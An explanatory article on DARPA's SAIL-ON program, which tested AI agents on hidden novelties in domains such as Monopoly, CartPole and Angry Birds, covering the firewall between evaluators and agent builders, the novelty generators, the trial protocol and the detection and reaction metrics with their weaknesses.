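# How DARPA's SAIL-ON program tested AI agents on hidden novelty

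## What SAIL-ON was and how it separated agent builders from evaluators

SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) was a research program run from 2019 to 2023 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. DARPA paid some teams to build AI agents and others to change the agents' worlds without warning, so it could measure whether the agents noticed and how well they coped. In the program, "agent" meant any AI system that carries out a task, from playing Monopoly to labelling photographs.

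Ted Senator, a program manager in DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, led SAIL-ON and used chess to explain it. In DARPA's launch announcement, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (14 February 2019), he described a game whose rules change partway through. The board might grow, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the winner might be whoever captures all the enemy pawns. An AI player would have to recognize that the game had changed, work out how, adapt its play, and then update its model of the game, all without retraining on a large data set.

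The military interest lay in that last condition. Makers of self-driving cars had collected data on rare events over tens of millions of miles, on roads with known rules. Senator thought it impractical to collect similar data for military vehicles that drive off-road in hostile territory, let alone for autonomous systems in the air or at sea.

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), on 15 March. It planned 42 months of work in three phases. The first phase gave teams 18 months to set up infrastructure and first capabilities. The other two would last 12 months each and set harder challenges, and DARPA could fund or drop them depending on progress and money. *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?* (Baker, 2020), a news article from the University of Southern California (USC), dates the start to November 2019,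 so the planned 42 months would have ended in spring 2023.

In the call, DARPA defined novelty as situations that violate "implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". For example, a chess engine's code may rely on the board having eight columns, even if its programmers never wrote that assumption down. A ninth column would then be a novelty for that engine, but it may not be for an engine that reads the board's width before each move. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) make the general point that something is novel only in comparison with some model or past experience.

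This definition is so broad that it also covers trivial changes. Chadwick and colleagues describe an agent whose world model caps missile range at 50 kilometers and which then meets a missile that flies 51. This is technically a novelty but probably harmless, and they set such "nuisance" cases aside. Kejriwal and Thomas, who built the program's Monopoly test, call the definition good but very broad in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025). The teams narrowed it by agreeing on a list of novelty types, which grew to eight.

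### The fault DARPA set out to correct

DARPA had several complaints about AI research in 2019. Successes such as AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and Libratus, which plays poker, depended on huge numbers of practice games under fixed rules. Researchers had no systematic way to describe or measure novelty. When they did test their systems on something new, they had usually created it themselves.

That last complaint follows closely from the definition of novelty as whatever breaks a designer's assumptions. A designer who knows that the test will enlarge the chessboard can hardly help building for larger boards, even without trying to cheat. By the day of the test, the larger board violates no assumption, and a good score mostly reflects what the designer knew beforehand.

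Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Introduction to open-world AI*, looking back on the program. They write that the same people had frequently designed and evaluated an agent, and that the resulting experiments misrepresented what agents could do in an open world. They say this often led to over-engineered systems that failed once deployed. The account comes from insiders, since Senator is one of its four authors and two others, Lawrence Holder and Bryan Loyall, led teams in the program. It is also the fullest published statement of the program's aim, which was novelty "truly unknown and unknowable to the agent and its designer". To achieve this, DARPA put a firewall between evaluators and agent designers, so that agent teams could not learn the test novelties before an evaluation. It also required every agent to work in several domains, or task worlds, such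 as a particular game.

### The three roles

DARPA divided the work into three technical areas. Evaluation teams (Technical Area 1) built the test domains and their novelties. Agent teams (Technical Area 2) built the AI systems under test. A government team (Technical Area 3) verified the agents and ran a military test. DARPA drew this team from government laboratories and federally funded research centers rather than from outside bidders.

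Each evaluation team had to choose a domain that already had a competent AI system, because that system's normal score would be the baseline for judging the effect of a change. The team then built a novelty generator, which is software that inserts novelties into the domain, and an interface for other teams' agents. DARPA preferred generators that produced unpredictable situations over ones that picked from a long list of prepared cases. The evaluation teams also had to jointly maintain the novelty hierarchy, the program's list of novelty types, and deliver a revised version every six months.

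DARPA expected each agent team to deliver a working system, a report within two weeks of each evaluation, and feedback to the evaluation teams on the generators. Bidders also had to declare what help their systems would need, such as a signal from the generator that a change had occurred, and DARPA asked them to explain how they would keep such hints to a minimum.

The government team was to validate the agents independently in every phase. It also had to build its own novelty generator for a military application that DARPA would select based on the team's Phase 1 analysis. It had to tailor the agents to that application for a final evaluation in Phase 3. Both the agent teams and the evaluation teams had to provide it with code, documentation and support.

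DARPA allowed only one evaluation team per domain and required each domain to serve at least two agent teams. Different agents would therefore face the same novelty generator, which makes their scores comparable. But without a second evaluator in the same domain, it is hard to tell whether the evaluation team's novelties were unusually easy or unusually favorable to one type of agent.

DARPA's conflict-of-interest rules addressed that kind of bias. A single proposal could cover only one technical area, but an organization could bid for both jobs by submitting two proposals. Each proposal then had to explain why the organization's own agent would gain no advantage over other organizations' agents when tested against its own generator. DARPA would accept, for example, a plan to stop information from flowing from the bidder's agent researchers to its evaluation researchers, or a promise to use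 other teams' domains for the evaluation, and it stated no preference between them.

Besides keeping agent builders from seeing the test, DARPA also worried about evaluators seeing the agents. It didn't want any novelty generator to be biased "in any unknown or subtle way" toward one approach. An evaluator who shares an office with people building a planning system may unintentionally invent novelties that planners handle well, even if nobody leaks anything.

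General federal rules on conflicts of interest also applied. Bidders had to disclose conflicting roles that might bias their judgment and submit a plan to mitigate them. DARPA barred contractors from doing the program's research while providing the agency with advisory or technical support.

### From plan to program

DARPA selected ten agent teams and six evaluation teams, according to Holder and colleagues. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), written by the developers of a Monopoly agent, is consistent with that account. It reports that an independent evaluator, "separately funded by DARPA", tested the agent against the other teams. The evaluation team had also programmed the agent's three opponents.

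The domains fell into two groups. In the interactive ones an agent acts and sees the consequences:

- Angry Birds, a game of launching birds at structures
- CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart
- Minecraft, a game of gathering and building
- Monopoly
- ViZDoom, a research version of the 1993 shooter *Doom*

In the two perceptual domains, image recognition and activity recognition, the agent classifies what it sees but cannot affect it. The government side prepared a separate military domain.

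By the end of the program, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and in the military domain. DARPA said it tested in several domains because it wanted techniques that did not depend on a particular game. This requirement also reinforced the firewall, because a team that had learned to guess how the Monopoly evaluators thought would gain little from it in Angry Birds.

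The program departed slightly from the plan. DARPA had asked each evaluation team for a generator in a single domain, but Holder and colleagues write of "one or more", and they list seven domains for six teams. Their list omits ride-sharing, an early domain. Baker reported in 2020 that USC's partners at Purdue University were working on it under a joint award then worth $1.2 million.

The six evaluation teams are hard to identify. Holder and colleagues give the number but not the names. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) credits sixteen teams and their leaders with the novelty hierarchy, which matches the total of ten agent teams and six evaluation teams, but it does not sort them by role. Five of the evaluation teams can be inferred from other documents, with varying confidence.

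| Evaluation team | Leader | Domain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| USC Information Sciences Institute, with Purdue | Mayank Kejriwal | Monopoly | Direct: Kejriwal and Thomas describe evaluating outside teams' agents |
| Australian National University | Jochen Renz | Angry Birds | Direct: Holder and colleagues count the Angry Birds paper as an evaluation team's work |
| Washington State University | Lawrence Holder | ViZDoom, probably CartPole | Strong for ViZDoom, weaker for CartPole |
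| University of Texas at Dallas | Eric Kildebeck | Minecraft, in a version called Polycraft | Inferred from authorship |
| PAR Government | Eric Robertson | Image recognition, perhaps other perceptual tasks | Inferred from software |

*Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) attributes the ViZDoom generator to Washington State University. The university's link to CartPole rests on a paper about a three-dimensional version, which Holder co-wrote. The evidence for PAR comes from the program's own code. The instructions in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Sail-On Client and Protocols* refer to an evaluation server that PAR had set up, and DARPA SAIL-ON's *Protocol API* includes feedback for image classification and for document transcription, a task that Holder and colleagues don't list.

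Authorship is weak evidence of who built agents and who evaluated them, because people from the two sides published together. Holder and colleagues count a 2024 paper by Goel and colleagues as an agent team's work, but its authors include both Matthias Scheutz, who led the team at Tufts University, and Kildebeck, the probable Minecraft evaluator. The paper came out after the program had ended, so it does not point to a leak.

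The sixth evaluation team remains unidentified. Holder and colleagues credit papers from Tufts, Charles River Analytics and Xerox PARC to agent designers, which suggests that these three were agent teams. Kitware was probably one too, since it announced a contract to help develop adaptive systems (Kitware, 2020). If the five attributions in the table are correct, the missing evaluator is one of seven organizations: the University of Maryland, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Rutgers, Georgia Tech, SRI International, Smart Information Flow Technologies or Raytheon BBN.

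The military side is better documented. Chadwick and colleagues, from the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, the Naval Research Laboratory and the research company CUBRC, describe a simulated mission in which an AI-controlled fighter jet must destroy an ammunition store while evading two missile launchers. A typical novelty increases the missiles' range. An agent that cannot detect the change keeps sending aircraft along a route that used to be safe, and loses them.

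### Secrecy and sharing in the same document

In its call for proposals, DARPA said the most important challenge for evaluation teams was to create novelties that neither the agents nor the researchers behind them could easily predict. The teams had to reconcile this with DARPA's requirements for collaboration. Evaluation teams were to give agent teams their generator software, along with documentation and technical support, "for use in evaluation", and both kinds of team were to update the novelty hierarchy together based on the results. Every contract was to include a clause on sharing information, and the lead researchers were to meet about every six months.

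If a generator invents situations unpredictably, a team with a copy of the software still cannot tell which one will come up in the test. This may be why DARPA preferred such generators to lists of prepared cases. But the copy does show the team what the software can change, so they can safely ignore everything else. If the generator only picks from a list, the team can see every possible test case.

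Holder and colleagues write that the program hid both the novelties and the schemes for generating them. Kejriwal and Thomas, for example, published a sample novelty generator for Monopoly but withheld the one they used in evaluations.

Agent builders and evaluators continued to develop the novelty hierarchy together. *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain* (Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues, 2022) lists all sixteen teams, including the agent builders, as members of the working group that wrote it. The group's table assigns each type of novelty to a phase of the program, beginning with new kinds of objects in Phase 1. Agent teams therefore had good reason to know what kind of change to prepare for in each phase, though not which change would come. This was a real concession in a program meant to keep its novelties unknowable, but it is hard to see how DARPA could have avoided it while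 asking the same researchers to work out a common theory of novelty.

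## Making hidden novelties and running a trial

An evaluation team first decided what to change in its domain. By the end of the program, the novelty hierarchy had eight types to choose from. Three concern single things (objects, agents and actions), two concern several things together (relations and interactions), and three concern what the program called complex phenomena (environment, goals and events). Under each type, an evaluator could add a new class of thing, alter an attribute, or change how the domain represents it.

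Holder and colleagues illustrate each type with a change to chess. The table lists their examples beside practice novelties from *CartPole Domain*, Washington State University's guide to its version of the balancing game, where the cart moves across a floor while loose blocks fly around the room and may hit it.

| Type | What changes | Chess example | CartPole practice novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
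| Objects | Things without a will | The board gains columns | The cart's mass changes |
| Agents | Things with a will | The opponent uses a new opening strategy | The blocks cannot move |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes more time per move | The blocks start out moving toward a random point |
| Relations | Static properties that link several things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | The blocks change size |
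| Interactions | Behavior that affects several things | Capturing a piece also costs the capturer a piece | The blocks attract each other |
| Environment | Elements independent of any one thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | Gravity acts on the blocks and pulls harder on cart and pole |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win | The center of the floor attracts the blocks |
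| Events | Series of changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay | New stationary blocks appear over time |

CartPole shows how loosely the novelty types fit some domains. It has no opponents, so the evaluators treated the blocks as agents and a pull toward the center of the floor as a goal. An AI system that handles this "goals" novelty has coped with a new force, which is a very different problem from coping with an opponent who has a new goal.

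The hierarchy also changed during the program. In Phase 1, CartPole's novelties fell under class, attribute and representation, which later became three ways of changing any of the eight types. In their 2023 paper, Doctor and colleagues still list the sixth type as "rules", meaning constraints that affect everything in the domain. In the final version, "environment" replaced "rules".

### Easy, medium and hard

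Evaluation teams also labelled novelties easy, medium or hard. In CartPole, the harder levels usually changed the same setting by a larger amount. In Phase 2, for instance, the pole's length went from 2 to 3, 5 or 8, and the chance that blocks started out moving toward the cart was 25, 50 or 75 percent. Friction in Phase 1 was an exception. The easy version added constant friction between cart and track, the medium version varied it from place to place, and the hard version reversed it so that it strengthened each push.

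It is unclear what the labels were meant to predict. Doctor and colleagues wrote that the labels referred to both detecting a novelty and coping with it. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, a longer treatment by Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), mentions only coping. One label can hardly cover both, since a larger change is often easier to detect but harder to cope with.

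No one could calculate the right label beforehand, either. Holder and colleagues report that the program found no clear set of variables that determines how hard a task is, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent. Even the size of a change is a poor guide to difficulty. Kejriwal and Thomas give an example from Monopoly, in which Boardwalk, one of the two blue properties, turns lime-green. Players must own every property of a color before they can build on any of them, so Boardwalk's owner can now build without owning the other blue property. Turning both blue properties lime-green changes more of the board but doesn't affect play.

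The two papers on domain complexity tried to define difficulty more rigorously. They separate complexity, the range of situations a domain can produce, from difficulty, the challenge of one particular novelty. They then divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists regardless of the agent, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent and its skills. For example, a big rock in the path matters to a robot vacuum cleaner but not to a robot bulldozer.

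Doctor and colleagues propose to estimate complexity from three properties. Dimensionality is the number of possible states and actions, or of features in a data set. Sparsity is how rare the successful paths are. Diversity (or heterogeneity) is how much the situations differ, and so how much an agent must know to handle them all. One property can increase while another decreases. The researchers give the example of a boulder in a maze, which adds a new kind of object but may make the maze easier to solve by blocking wrong turns.

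In 2020, Pereyda and Holder proposed an agent-based measure that defines a task's complexity as the sum of the complexities of the simplest agents that can reach each possible score. In a CartPole test, the researchers trained neural networks under one strength of gravity, tested them under another, and counted the layers a network needed to reach half the maximum score or all of it. Networks generally needed more layers when gravity increased, and less so when it decreased. The measure is empirical, but it can't label a novelty in advance because someone first has to train a range of agents and test them on the changed task. The result also applies only to that family of agents.

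### Novelties written by hand and by machine

The Monopoly team used a simulator called GNOME (Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments). Bercasio and colleagues explain that a programmer creates a GNOME novelty by swapping one of the game's functions for another that takes the same inputs. For example, the function that pays a player $200 for passing Go could be replaced by one that charges a wealth tax. The makers of the Angry Birds domain also edited the game's code, changing the physical properties of existing objects or adding new classes of object.

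For evaluations early in the program, Kejriwal and Thomas used a library of roughly 45 to 50 novelties. This was closer to the list of prepared cases DARPA had hoped to avoid than to an unpredictable generator. They did add some randomness. For example, a dice novelty might randomly set the number of dice, from three to five, before each game.

In *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation* (2022), Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues at Parallax Advanced Research, an Ohio research organization, object that hand-made novelties carry the biases of the people who make them. An agent may cope with every novelty an expert thought of and still fail on the ones that matter, which no expert anticipated.

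Their alternative is a program that rewrites a formal description of a domain. The description is written in a language that AI planning researchers use, and it lists the types of object, the actions and events, the conditions under which each action or event can happen, and its effects. The program applies any of 24 transformations, such as removing a condition from an action or adding a new event. Applying just one transformation can produce at least 42,794 variants of a benchmark planning problem called Termes and 1,570,323 of another called Data Network.

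Most random edits make useless tests, so the researchers defined three filters. Let E be the original environment, E′ the changed one, and V(π, E) the expected score in E of an agent that follows policy π, a rule for choosing actions.

- A change is relevant if it affects the score of some policy, so that V(π, E) ≠ V(π, E′).
- It is noticeable if some policy almost always leads to experiences in E′ that it almost never leads to in E.
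- It is controllable if some policy π′ does better in the changed environment than π\*, the best policy for the original: V(π′, E′) > V(π\*, E′).

Unlike DARPA's, these definitions describe a difference between two environments, regardless of what the agent has learned or assumed. An evaluator can therefore compare several agents on the same change, but that change might not violate any of their assumptions.

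Dannenhauer and colleagues tested 136 generated changes to Data Network. For each change, a planning program made one plan from the changed description and one from the original, and a simulator ran both in the changed domain. A change counted as relevant if the two plans' costs differed on any of ten specially built problems. The researchers then repeated the comparison on the benchmark's own problems, where all 136 changes also had some effect.

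Many of the effects were small, though, so an agent loses little by ignoring those changes. Several changes made the problems easier, a few made them trivial, and only a few made them slightly harder. The researchers did not test controllability, the property an adaptation test needs most. Without it, an agent gains nothing from learning, because the best policy for the old world is still the best for the new one.

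Bercasio and colleagues, including Dannenhauer, put a person back into the process. A developer writes the formal description, uses the generator to produce about 100 candidates, and looks through them for promising ones. The developer then programs a chosen novelty into the real simulator, runs a baseline agent with and without it, and revises or discards it if the agent's results barely change. Once the description is ready, each novelty takes two to four hours. Bercasio and colleagues say this is faster than working by hand but give no timings for manual work.

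Most of the resulting novelties severely disrupted the baseline agents. In Monopoly, one learning agent won 69 percent of normal games, and its number of wins changed by more than 9 percent under eleven of twelve novelties. When players paid rent only if the property's owner was in jail, its wins fell by over 99 percent. In ViZDoom, an agent that won 99.1 percent of normal games won between 0 and 52.6 percent under six novelties. It won no games when each turn rotated it an extra 15 degrees to the left.

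These figures again measure relevance, meaning how much each novelty disrupted the baseline. Bercasio and colleagues ran no adaptive agents, so a win rate of zero could mean either that the baseline failed to adjust or that no agent could have won. A novelty that makes winning impossible would be useless for comparing agents.

Parallax's method considerably widens the pool of ideas, but human bias still affects the test in two ways. The developer picks from the candidates, and the generator can only rearrange what its author put into the description. For example, the Monopoly description included an extra turn after certain dice rolls, although the simulator had no such rule. The generator then produced novelties about extra turns, and these strayed too far from the real game.

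### What the agent teams could see

Each evaluation team had to give agent teams practice material without revealing the test. Washington State University put code in a public repository, WSU-SAILON-NG, which Holder and colleagues cite for the ViZDoom generator. The repository contains "mock" novelties of all eight types for both CartPole and ViZDoom, which teams could run on their own computers.

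For the real experiments, an agent connected over the internet to a server at the university. WSU's *Installing and Running Novelty Generator* explains that the public login supplied only a small set of normal data, and that teams had to request other credentials to run an experiment with novelties. The agent received sensor readings and sent back actions, while the code for the novelties stayed on the server. According to DARPA SAIL-ON's *Welcome to Sail-On Client's documentation!*, image and video agents similarly communicated with a remote evaluation server through client software.

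*CartPole Domain* also lists novelties by program phase, apparently the ones used in the evaluations, and the mock novelties were fairly close to them. In the mock version of an "actions" novelty, blocks start moving toward a random point, while in the Phase 2 version they start moving toward the cart. The mock "events" novelty adds stationary blocks over time, and the Phase 3 version adds ordinary ones. The Phase 1 and Phase 2 lists both start with a longer pole. If these lists record the evaluations, any team that learned of the Phase 1 novelty had good reason to prepare for long poles.

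For Monopoly, Kejriwal and Thomas kept the simulator, the players and the novelty generator as separate programs. They published the simulator, the three opponents and a sample novelty generator, so an outside team could develop its agent against the real game and opponents, then hand it over to play under rules it had never seen.

This separation relied partly on trust. A change to the game may show up in its data format, for instance as a new field in the message that describes the board. Kejriwal and Thomas expected teams not to exploit such cues deliberately, and to use only their prior model of the game and what any player could observe. They also ran each agent before the formal evaluation to check that it did not crash. They occasionally released small sets of novelties from past evaluations so that teams could improve before facing the rest.

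Before an evaluation, an agent team knew the normal domain, the interface, the novelty hierarchy and some earlier novelties. In the final phase it also knew the vocabulary for describing a change, because agents had to report the kind of novelty they found in terms both sides had agreed on. For CartPole, this vocabulary has seven entities (such as cart, pole and block), twelve attributes (such as mass, speed and friction) and six directions of change, which make 504 combinations, many of them meaningless. A team did not know which change would come, how large it would be or when it would start, but it could have gone through every combination and considered how its agent would respond.

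### Running a trial

A trial is a sequence of instances, and an instance is one unit of the task, such as one game of Monopoly, one image, or one attempt to balance the pole. Pinto, Renz and colleagues set out the protocol in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (2022), which Holder and colleagues cite for the program's metrics.

The agent first trains on normal instances only. In the trial, it gets more normal instances until the evaluator switches permanently to the novel version. Kejriwal and Thomas give the example of a 40-game Monopoly tournament in which the first nine games follow the usual rules and the rest contain the novelty. The agent does not know when the switch will come or how many instances will follow it. It gets one attempt at each instance, in a fixed order, so it cannot practice on the changed game before its results count.

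The normal opening is a control that shows how well the agent performs when nothing has changed and whether it raises false alarms. Hiding the switch point stops an agent from raising its alarm at a preset time. In Monopoly, however, the switch point varied only within a narrow range between tournaments, so a team that worked out the range could still have guessed the point fairly well.

Because the novelty persists, the trial tests adaptation to a lasting change. An agent can reasonably dismiss one strange game as a fluke, but over thirty in a row it benefits from changing how it plays. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know only one change will occur per trial. This makes the task easier than adapting outside the laboratory, because an agent never has to check whether the world has changed back.

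At each instance, the evaluator records the agent's score on the task and its estimate of the probability that the world has changed. The agent also sets a threshold, and any estimate above it counts as an alarm. The Monopoly evaluators asked for a yes-or-no signal instead of a probability. Recording the alarm separately from the score can expose an agent that notices a change but cannot cope with it, or one that keeps winning without noticing the change.

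Pinto and colleagues also assume that normal and novel instances never overlap, but some of the program's novelties probably broke this assumption. In the easy version of CartPole's "actions" novelty, blocks have only a 25 percent chance of being pushed toward the cart. Otherwise they presumably get the usual random push, which may also send them toward the cart. So a single instance can look normal, and an agent can detect the change only from a pattern over many instances. A loaded die in Monopoly poses the same problem.

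A baseline agent, which plays the normal domain well but cannot handle novelty, also goes through the trial. Its score after the switch shows how much the novelty harms a competent system that doesn't adjust. If the tested agent recovers and the baseline does not, that does not necessarily mean the tested agent adapted. A resilient agent, whose method never depended on what changed, would also outscore the baseline.

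After each trial, the agent returns to the state it was in at the end of training. Evaluators run many trials with the same novelty, and without the reset, later trials would largely test the agent's memory of earlier ones. But because of the reset, evaluators cannot tell whether an agent gets better at handling surprises as it meets more of them. At Washington State University (WSU), at least, evaluators also had to trust the teams to do the reset, since the agents ran on the teams' own computers and WSU instructed the teams to restore the saved version themselves.

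### Telling the agent about the change

Evaluators ran trials under two conditions. Under "system detection", the agent had to discover the novelty on its own. Under "given detection", the evaluator told it when the novelty began. Program staff called this signal the red light.

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)* describes both conditions for image and video recognition. The server sends the agent a small batch of items at a time. For each item, the agent returns a probability for every class it knows and one for "unknown". Under system detection, the agent must also judge whether the novelty has appeared in the batch. Under given detection, the server identifies the first novel image or video before the test starts. CartPole's server instead sent a marker with every sensor reading, and the marker labelled the current attempt as novel, normal or unknown.

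In given-detection trials, the agent is told that a novelty is present, so it doesn't have to notice the novelty itself. If it still does badly, it cannot cope with the novelty even when it knows one is present. If it does well when told but badly when not told, the more likely cause is that it failed to notice the novelty.

Agents could also receive hints about what had changed. In *CartPole Domain*, the lowest setting gives no hint, and each of the next four adds one fact: the type of novelty, the entity, the attribute and the direction of change. For the first mock novelty, the full hint is that the novelty is type 1 and the cart's mass has increased. Washington State's generator could run every novelty at every difficulty once without the signal, then with the signal at each of the five hint settings.

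An evaluator can compare these runs to find which missing fact holds an agent back. If the agent's score jumps once it learns that the cart's mass has changed, it could adapt but had not worked out what was different. A flat score is harder to interpret, because the agent may be unable to adapt even with full information, or its designers may not have written code to use the hint.

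## Scoring detection and performance after novelty

Evaluators scored an agent's alarms and its task performance separately, as DARPA had asked in its 2019 call. DARPA wanted both measured against the number of novel examples the agent had encountered, such as the number of poker hands since sevens became wild. By the end, the program used eight scores, which Holder and colleagues list in their 2025 overview. Three measure detection, and five measure "reaction", the program's word for how well an agent performs after the novelty appears.

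### Did the agent notice?

A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent raises its first alarm after the novelty appears. If it raises one any earlier, the trial is a false positive, whatever the agent does later. If it never raises one, the trial is a miss. The three detection scores are:

- CDT = correctly detected trials ÷ all trials
- FP = trials with at least one alarm before the novelty ÷ all trials
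- FN-CDT = novel instances missed before the first alarm, averaged over correctly detected trials only

FN stands for false negative, a novel instance that the agent mistook for a normal one. A good agent has a high CDT, a low FP and a low FN-CDT.

Suppose an agent goes through four trials. It raises the alarm after missing 5 novel instances in one trial and 15 in another. In the third trial it raises a false alarm, and in the fourth it raises no alarm. Its CDT is 2/4 (50 percent), its FP is 1/4 (25 percent), and its FN-CDT is (5 + 15)/2 = 10 instances.

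Researchers more often score detectors by accuracy (the share of all instances the detector labels correctly), precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and recall (the share of novel instances it flags). Pinto and colleagues argue that these measures are misleading here because they depend on how many normal and novel instances a trial contains. In a trial with 10 normal instances and 100 novel ones, an agent that reports novelty from the first instance onward scores 91 percent on accuracy and precision and 100 percent on recall, but it has detected nothing and its CDT is zero.

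Balanced accuracy corrects for the unequal numbers of normal and novel instances by averaging the success rates on each. But it gives this agent 0.5, the same score as an agent that never raises an alarm.

A false alarm also lowers accuracy less if the agent raises it one instance before the switch than if it raises it at the start. Pinto and colleagues consider the two errors equally bad, since in neither case could the agent have known how many normal instances were left. None of the standard measures gives the delay before a correct detection.

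They demonstrated the problem in Angry Birds, where an instance is one level of the game. Two agents, A and B, faced 18 novelties in 50 trials each. Every trial had 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 novel ones. Three of the published cases show how far the measures can diverge.

| Case | Accuracy | Recall | CDT | FP | Mean levels missed (FN-CDT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Agent A, novelty 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0% | 10% | No correct detections |
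| 3: Agent B, novelty 8 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 54% | 0% | 52.89 |
| 7: Agent A, novelty 15 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 84% | 16% | 8.83 |

Agent A had slightly better accuracy and recall in case 1 than Agent B had in case 3, even though Agent A never correctly detected novelty 1. Its only alarms, in 5 of the 50 trials, came too early. Agent B correctly detected novelty 8 in 27 trials and raised no false alarms. In case 7, Agent A's accuracy and recall of 0.93 don't show that it reported a change too early in 8 trials.

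Case 3 also exposes a weakness in CDT, which is that an agent gets full credit for a single alarm in 100 novel levels. If Agent B had kept its alarm on after each first detection, its recall would have been about 0.25. The reported 0.04 suggests that the alarm usually switched off again. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents stick to their verdict. For agents that don't, the researchers suggest counting only trials in which the alarm stays on to the end, but the program's final list has no such score.

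### How well did the agent cope?

The reaction scores compare the agent with the baseline agent. Let P be the average task score, such as the share of Monopoly games won or of images classified correctly. In the 2025 overview, the two basic formulas are:

- Novelty reaction performance: NRP = P(agent, after novelty) ÷ P(baseline, before novelty)
- Performance task improvement: PTI = P(agent, after novelty) ÷ [P(agent, after novelty) + P(baseline, after novelty)]

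An NRP of 1 means the agent performs as well in the changed world as a competent system did in the normal one. A PTI of 0.5 means the agent performs as well as a baseline facing the same novelty, and a higher PTI means it performs better.

The program calculated NRP over all novel instances (overall NRP) and over the first 10 percent of them (initial NRP). It calculated PTI over the same two ranges (overall and initial PTI) and over the last 10 percent (asymptotic PTI).

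Suppose the baseline scores 0.80 before the novelty and 0.40 throughout the period after it. An adapting agent averages 0.60 over that period, scoring 0.40 in the first tenth and 0.72 in the last. A resilient agent scores 0.60 throughout.

| Score | Calculation for the adapting agent | Adapting agent | Resilient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall NRP | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Initial NRP | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
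| Overall PTI | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Initial PTI | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Asymptotic PTI | 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.40) | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The adapting agent and the resilient agent have identical overall scores, although only the adapting agent learned something. Only their initial and asymptotic scores differ. The adapting agent matches the baseline at first and later outperforms it, while the resilient agent outperforms the baseline by the same amount throughout.

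Even this comparison can't distinguish a resilient agent from one that works out the change within a level or two, because both will have the same flat scores. Pinto and colleagues had this problem with another measure, double-ended NRP, which the program later left off its list. It divides the agent's final score by the sum of its initial and final scores, so 0.5 means no improvement. They acknowledge that a value near 0.5 could mean either that the agent did not adjust or that it adjusted at once. When Agent B beat the baseline with a flat score on one novelty, they still concluded that it had adapted, although resilience would explain the result equally well.

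A related gap is that none of the five formulas includes the tested agent's own score before the novelty. An agent that was already better than the baseline can therefore reach a PTI above 0.5 without adapting. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues (2025) tested OTACON, a system that works out from household sensors what a resident is doing. OTACON and its baseline used the same kind of classifier, but OTACON's developers had tuned theirs further, and it sometimes beat the baseline before anything had changed. The evaluation software for that study also reports performance before and after novelty, so readers can check whether an agent was already ahead.

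Other researchers compare an agent with itself. In *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for open-world agents, "novelty impact" is the agent's score before the novelty minus its score immediately afterwards. In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) run the trained agent in the changed world without letting it learn, then subtract the score of an agent that acts at random from its score. They call the difference resilience.

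In their demonstration, an agent learned to open a door with one key, and then only a different key worked. Its resilience was 0.05. It scored 0.22 after one episode of further learning and levelled off near 0.8 about 300,000 steps later. Almost all of its recovery came from learning, which the SAIL-ON scores alone could not have shown.

### How individual scores go wrong

FN-CDT averages the delay only over trials in which an agent correctly detects the change, so an agent that catches only obvious novelties looks fast. For example, one agent might detect the change in only one of ten trials, after missing 2 instances. A second agent might do equally well in that trial and also detect the other nine changes, after missing 20 instances each time. The second agent is the better detector, but its mean delay is 18.2 instances, compared with 2 for the first.

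Pinto and colleagues would generally prefer the agent with the higher CDT, since its speed could still improve. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) instead averages the delay over all episodes with a novelty. This prevents an agent from improving its average by missing the hard cases, but evaluators must choose what delay to assign when the agent never detects the novelty. In the four-trial example, counting the miss as 100 missed instances raises the mean delay from 10 to 40.

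CDT has a more serious loophole. The Angry Birds novelties always arrived after 10 to 20 normal levels, so an agent that ignored the game and always reported novelty at level 21 would get a perfect CDT and no false positives. If all switch points were equally likely, it would miss 5 novel levels on average. Only one of the ten detection cases that Pinto and colleagues published shows a real agent doing better, with a CDT of 100 percent and 4.3 levels missed.

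In response to this objection, Holder, Eaves and colleagues write that an agent that waits gets a worse FN-CDT and typically doesn't know when, or whether, novelty will come. In their tests, an agent also learned whether its classifications were right only after it had reported novelty, so a late alarm delayed its recovery.

These penalties are mild when the switch point varies little. In the smart-home trials, novelty arrived between days 30 and 50 of 200. An alarm on day 51 of every trial would come roughly ten days late on average and leave about 150 days for recovery. A trial with no novelty would be a better safeguard, because any alarm in it would be false. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.metrics* shows that the program's software could process such a trial, but the protocol of Pinto and colleagues puts a novelty in every trial.

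A different problem with NRP is that it mixes the agent's skill with the difficulty of the changed task. Pinto and colleagues call a novelty a hazard if even the best agents must score lower than the baseline did in the normal game, and a bonus if they can score higher. Their reaction results use a version of NRP in which 0.5, rather than 1, means the agent matched the baseline's score in the normal game.

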